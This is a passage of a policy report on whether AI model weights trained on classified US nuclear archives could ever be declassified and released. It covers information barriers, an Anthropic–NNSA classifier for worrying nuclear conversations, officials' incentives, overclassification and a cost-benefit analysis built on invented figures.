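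The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built their own. The country that owns the warhead must be sure that the instrument reveals nothing beyond the light, and the inspector that the light reflects the actual measurement. One solution is to build several identical instruments and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

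Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose an instrument counts the coats of lacquer on the Heron, which are known to number between 1 and 32. An inspector who could choose a new threshold each time would ask whether there are more than 16, then, if not, whether there are more than 8, and would have the exact number after five answers. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. Users can ask a language model any question and get a long answer, so it can reveal far more.

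In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check whether a warhead is real without recording the secret measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real warhead would add 300 counts to one neutron detector and 700 to another. Before the measurement, the owner secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. If the warhead is real, both detectors total about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about how many counts the warhead added to each. A fake would usually produce uneven totals. To prevent cheating, the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use on the object being tested and which to use on a warhead already known to be real.

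Published weights have no such protection, but an information barrier might help test a model before release. A sealed computer that both the laboratory and outside experts had inspected could put the classified questions to the model and display only "pass" or "fail". Outsiders would then have more than the laboratory's word for the result, although they would still have to trust that the questions were good. Information barriers have mostly been used in research and demonstrations, so they have no long operational record.

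### A classifier built from shareable indicators

Anthropic and NNSA avoided having to sanitize a model by building a classifier from material they could share. The classifier was meant to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

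NNSA could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples NNSA had supplied, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

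Those percentages imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 4 percent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, recognized them as harmless.

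The detection rate would be far too low for certifying weights, since a model that withheld 94.8 percent of 1,000 secrets would still reveal 52. But the classifier's errors don't reveal RD. If NNSA kept RD out of everything it gave Anthropic, as it evidently intended, the training material contained none for the classifier to memorize. The list of warning signs could still show an outsider what worries NNSA, but officials could read every line before sharing it. The Department of Energy's public booklet of indicators similarly lists words that may point to RD in a document without stating which facts are classified.

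A weapons laboratory could prepare training data in the same way. Cleared experts who know the Heron archive could write a new unclassified handbook on lacquering, and a classifier could review it line by line and as a whole. The laboratory could then train a model on the handbook alone. The experts might still include a secret by mistake or reveal one through what they emphasized, but reviewers could look for it in readable text. The model would learn only what the experts wrote down, so it would miss any useful patterns in the archive that they had never noticed.

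## Who would gain and who would answer for a release

Even if a laboratory had good evidence that its model held no secrets, an official at the Energy Department would have to approve the release. That official would answer for any leak, while most of the benefit would go to others, so the official might well refuse.

### Who wants a release

The Office of Classification has the least to gain, because it neither builds nor uses the models. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) recommends making public access a primary responsibility of the department's declassification office, instead of a secondary task that competes with more traditional goals.

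NNSA wants AI quickly, but it can get most of what it wants on classified systems. In *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*, Jamison (2026) reports a speech in which the agency's head said that federal purchasing, which traditionally takes five to seven years, is now too slow for AI. NNSA's laboratories used AI to design its showpiece, a test vehicle called Aires Tide, which they dropped from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. NNSA (2026) says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. The agency got this speed without publishing any weights. The laboratories used a commercial model for the design, and Williams (2026) says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that only the US government can see the model's outputs when it runs on their classified computers,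 which have no outside connection.

Williams seems willing to take risks. He told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*, that his hardest decisions "come with a lot of risk" and that there was "a lot of resistance". But his examples were a plutonium contract and a search for commercial partners to supply lithium. This kind of pressure is more likely to spread models among cleared staff than to put them on the internet.

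The laboratories are probably divided. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), dated July 1992 and based on more than 200 interviews, reports that many laboratory scientists thought classification hurt their work by limiting contact with outside researchers. Developers of simulation codes felt this strongly, as did scientists trying to produce fusion energy by firing lasers or particle beams at small fuel pellets. People in the weapons program generally resisted declassification. The argument over the fusion work had led to at least eight major reviews, four of them in the previous two years. Scientists who want to publish a model could easily have the same argument today with colleagues who worry about proliferation.

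Model developers have little reason to push for a release. If a laboratory had fine-tuned a company's closed model, publishing the weights would give away the company's product, so the company would probably object even if the weights contained no secrets. The developer of an open model would have no such objection, but it would gain little because its original weights are already public.

The Defense Department would share the decision on whether to declassify some facts about military use, and its forces would be at risk if a leak exposed a weakness in a weapon. It would gain little from a public model, since its staff could use the classified one.

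Congress requires the Energy Department to report mistaken releases of RD, but it also passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which led inspectors general to look for needless classification. A leaked weapon design would be an obvious subject for a congressional hearing, but a useful model that never left a laboratory would attract much less attention because few people outside would know it existed.

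### Penalties for one kind of mistake

The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosing classified information without authorization. An official who approved a release in good faith would probably not face prosecution, but could lose their job or reputation if someone extracted a weapon design from the weights.

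Officials are rarely punished for needless secrecy, though they can be for improper disclosure. In *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information. A Pentagon committee noticed the same imbalance in 1956, as did a House subcommittee in 1958 and the 9/11 Commission in 2004. The current executive order allows agencies to punish even negligent overclassification, but Goitein says they have no regular way of detecting it. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits to having disciplined people for mishandling documents, including some who did so accidentally, but never for overclassifying them.

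These accounts mostly concern National Security Information. The National Research Council found a similar bias in the Energy Department's own system, and thought it was stronger because a mistaken declassification may be impossible to undo. In its 1997 review for the department, Narath's group wrote of "timidity" about declassifying and proposed letting the Secretary reclassify information that the department had released by mistake. That might make officials more willing to declassify facts that few people would notice, but it would not retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

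Some rules favor openness. One bars classifying new information when the need for secrecy is in significant doubt. The Code of Federal Regulations section *How is information initially determined to be RD?* forbids using classification to hide inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

The rule about doubt would rarely help a laboratory that wanted to release weights, because it doesn't cover facts that are already secret. It could help if a model produced a new fact and the Director wasn't sure it needed protection.

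The bans are broader, but they depend on motive, which is hard to prove. They would forbid an official from withholding a model because its answers showed that the Heron program had wasted money on lacquer, but the official could usually give a security reason as well. Officials rarely state such motives openly. One exception is a 1947 memo, quoted by Goitein, in which an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

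On paper, staff can safely challenge a classification decision, because the regulations require agencies to protect them from retribution. Courts offer less help. According to the National Research Council, judges can review whether an agency has properly classified National Security Information, but it is unclear whether they can do the same for Restricted Data. Even when judges have the power, they usually defer to the agency because they doubt their own expertise. They would probably be no more confident about a model's 8 billion weights than about a memo.

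### What reviews have found about overclassification

Many people interviewed for the Department of Energy's 1992 study thought the department classified too much, but they disagreed about what it should release. Some thought it had already released too much. The study suggested declassifying the yields of all nuclear tests, total stocks of nuclear materials, and the composition of waste leaving the department's sites.

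The department once found traces of mercury-thallium, a hazardous material, downstream from its Kansas City plant. At the time, even the material's link to the weapons program was classified, which threatened to cause serious trouble with environmental regulators. The department eventually declassified both the link and the quantities.

Goitein cites two estimates for the whole government. A Defense Department official put overclassification at 50 percent, and a Reagan-era official thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 1970 a Pentagon task force reported that the government could perhaps cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, found that nothing in the classification system's daily operation had limited its growth. *A Proposal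 to Reduce Government* (2015) quotes the board's description of current practices as "outmoded" and "unsustainable".

These percentages are impressions rather than measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* notes that overclassification has no generally accepted definition. The findings also provide little evidence about weapon designs. Members of the public who gave their views to Narath's group wanted much more openness in general, but they broadly agreed that critical design information should stay secret. The evidence of overclassification is therefore a good reason to question the markings on waste records or production totals, but not to release a model trained on designs.

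### Weighing the benefit against the risk

A simple comparison shows why even an unbiased official might refuse. A release is worthwhile on average if

benefit of release > probability of a leak × harm from a leak

Suppose publishing the Heron model would save outside researchers $5 million, and a leak of the designs in its archive would do $10 billion of harm. The release would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak were below 1 in 2,000 ($5 million divided by $10 billion), so a 99.9 percent chance that the model is safe would not be enough.

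The benefit of a release should include only what people couldn't get another way. If retraining on the unclassified documents would provide 90 percent of a $5 million benefit, cleaning and publishing the original weights adds only $500,000. The table shows how the acceptable risk changes, again with invented figures.

| Archive and alternative | Added benefit | Harm from a leak | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
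|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon designs, no other model available | $5 million | $10 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weapon designs, retrained model available | $500,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Purchasing records, no other model available | $5 million | $20 million | 1 in 4 |

The last row shows the main objection to refusing every release. If an archive contains only minor secrets, an official can do more good than harm by publishing, even if the chance of a leak is quite large.

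Nobody knows the real probabilities. Officials would need about 6,000 similar releases without a leak to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 release in 2,000 leads to one. No such release is on record, so they would have to rely on testing and judgment.

The official's own incentives make approval even less likely. Suppose the chance of a leak from the first model in the table is 1 in 4,000. The expected harm is then $2.5 million, so the public would gain on average from a release. But if the official would get one unit of credit for approving it and lose 10,000 units if there were a leak, the expected loss is 2.5 units. That is more than the credit, so a self-interested official would refuse.

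This comparison only partly fits the rules. The Department of Energy's 1992 study reads the legal phrase "undue risk" as requiring officials to weigh risks against benefits, but that phrase applies to declassifying facts. Reviewers can't clear a file that still contains a secret, however useful the file is. But someone has to decide how much testing is enough, and the stakes are bound to affect that decision. Narath's group advised officials judging what might help an adversary to err on the side of protection.

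### How quickly old weights lose value

The benefit also shrinks while a laboratory waits for approval. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, it finds the date when a closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grew only because 29 days had passed without a change to the weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

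Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. On these figures, a model with the general abilities of today's best closed model will probably be free to download within a few months.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes the best open model available, then spends 18 months on unlearning, testing and review. If the model's value to outsiders halves every six months, a benefit of $5 million falls to $625,000, and the highest acceptable chance of a leak falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 16,000. By then, anyone could download a better general model, so the main reason to want the old one would be what it had learned from the archive, which is also what reviewers worry about most.

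The secrets lose value much more slowly than the model does. Narath's group held that no nuclear weapon design is obsolete, since an old design may still help a country or terrorist group that has none. A long review can therefore remove most of the reason for releasing a model while leaving the possible harm almost unchanged.

General indexes may understate how long a specialized model stays useful. A model that predicts the results of experiments nobody can repeat could be valuable for many years. But if those experiments were nuclear tests, the predictions could well be secret too. Rather than release an ordinary language model, a laboratory would usually do better to train a newer open model on the unclassified documents.

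### The case for releasing anyway

The scientists interviewed for the 1992 study complained, with reason, that weapons laboratories no longer had a monopoly on the skills they needed. The study concluded that closer ties with universities and industry would probably speed up research and make good people easier to hire. A full clearance then took a year or more. If a laboratory published a model, a professor without a clearance could test it, find its mistakes and build on it immediately.

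Secrecy is also expensive. The Air Force saved about $80 million a year by declassifying space shuttle flights that carried its research equipment, according to the same study. Fourteen companies in a survey had paid about $44 million in salaries to employees waiting for clearances. Publishing a cleaned copy of a model would save much less, because the laboratory would still have to guard the archive and the original weights. The laboratory would save more if reviewers found that the model had never needed classification, because it could then move the model to ordinary computers.

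The argument from public accountability is strongest for records about health and the environment. People who commented on the department's policies in the 1990s wanted these records to estimate past radiation releases and check cleanup plans. The regulations forbid officials from using classification to delay the release of information that concerns only the environment or public and worker health. A model trained on cleanup files could help residents find information in decades of paperwork, but the department could achieve much the same by publishing the files and letting people search them.

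Classifying harmless models may also weaken the protection of dangerous ones. The 1992 study warned that overclassification interferes with protecting truly sensitive information, and Goitein adds that officials who lose respect for the system start to follow its rules less carefully. If a laboratory marked every model Secret RD, including one that only sorts purchase orders, its staff might take the marking less seriously on a model that had learned weapon designs.

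The National Research Council suggested ways to discourage needless secrecy. The department could count openness in performance reviews, require written reasons for keeping a subject classified, and ask an outside board for public but nonbinding advice. If it refused to declassify weights, it could state in writing which test the model had failed, or that no suitable test existed. A laboratory would then know whether more work might change the decision. The department might have to leave out which secret the model had revealed, because naming it could reveal it again.
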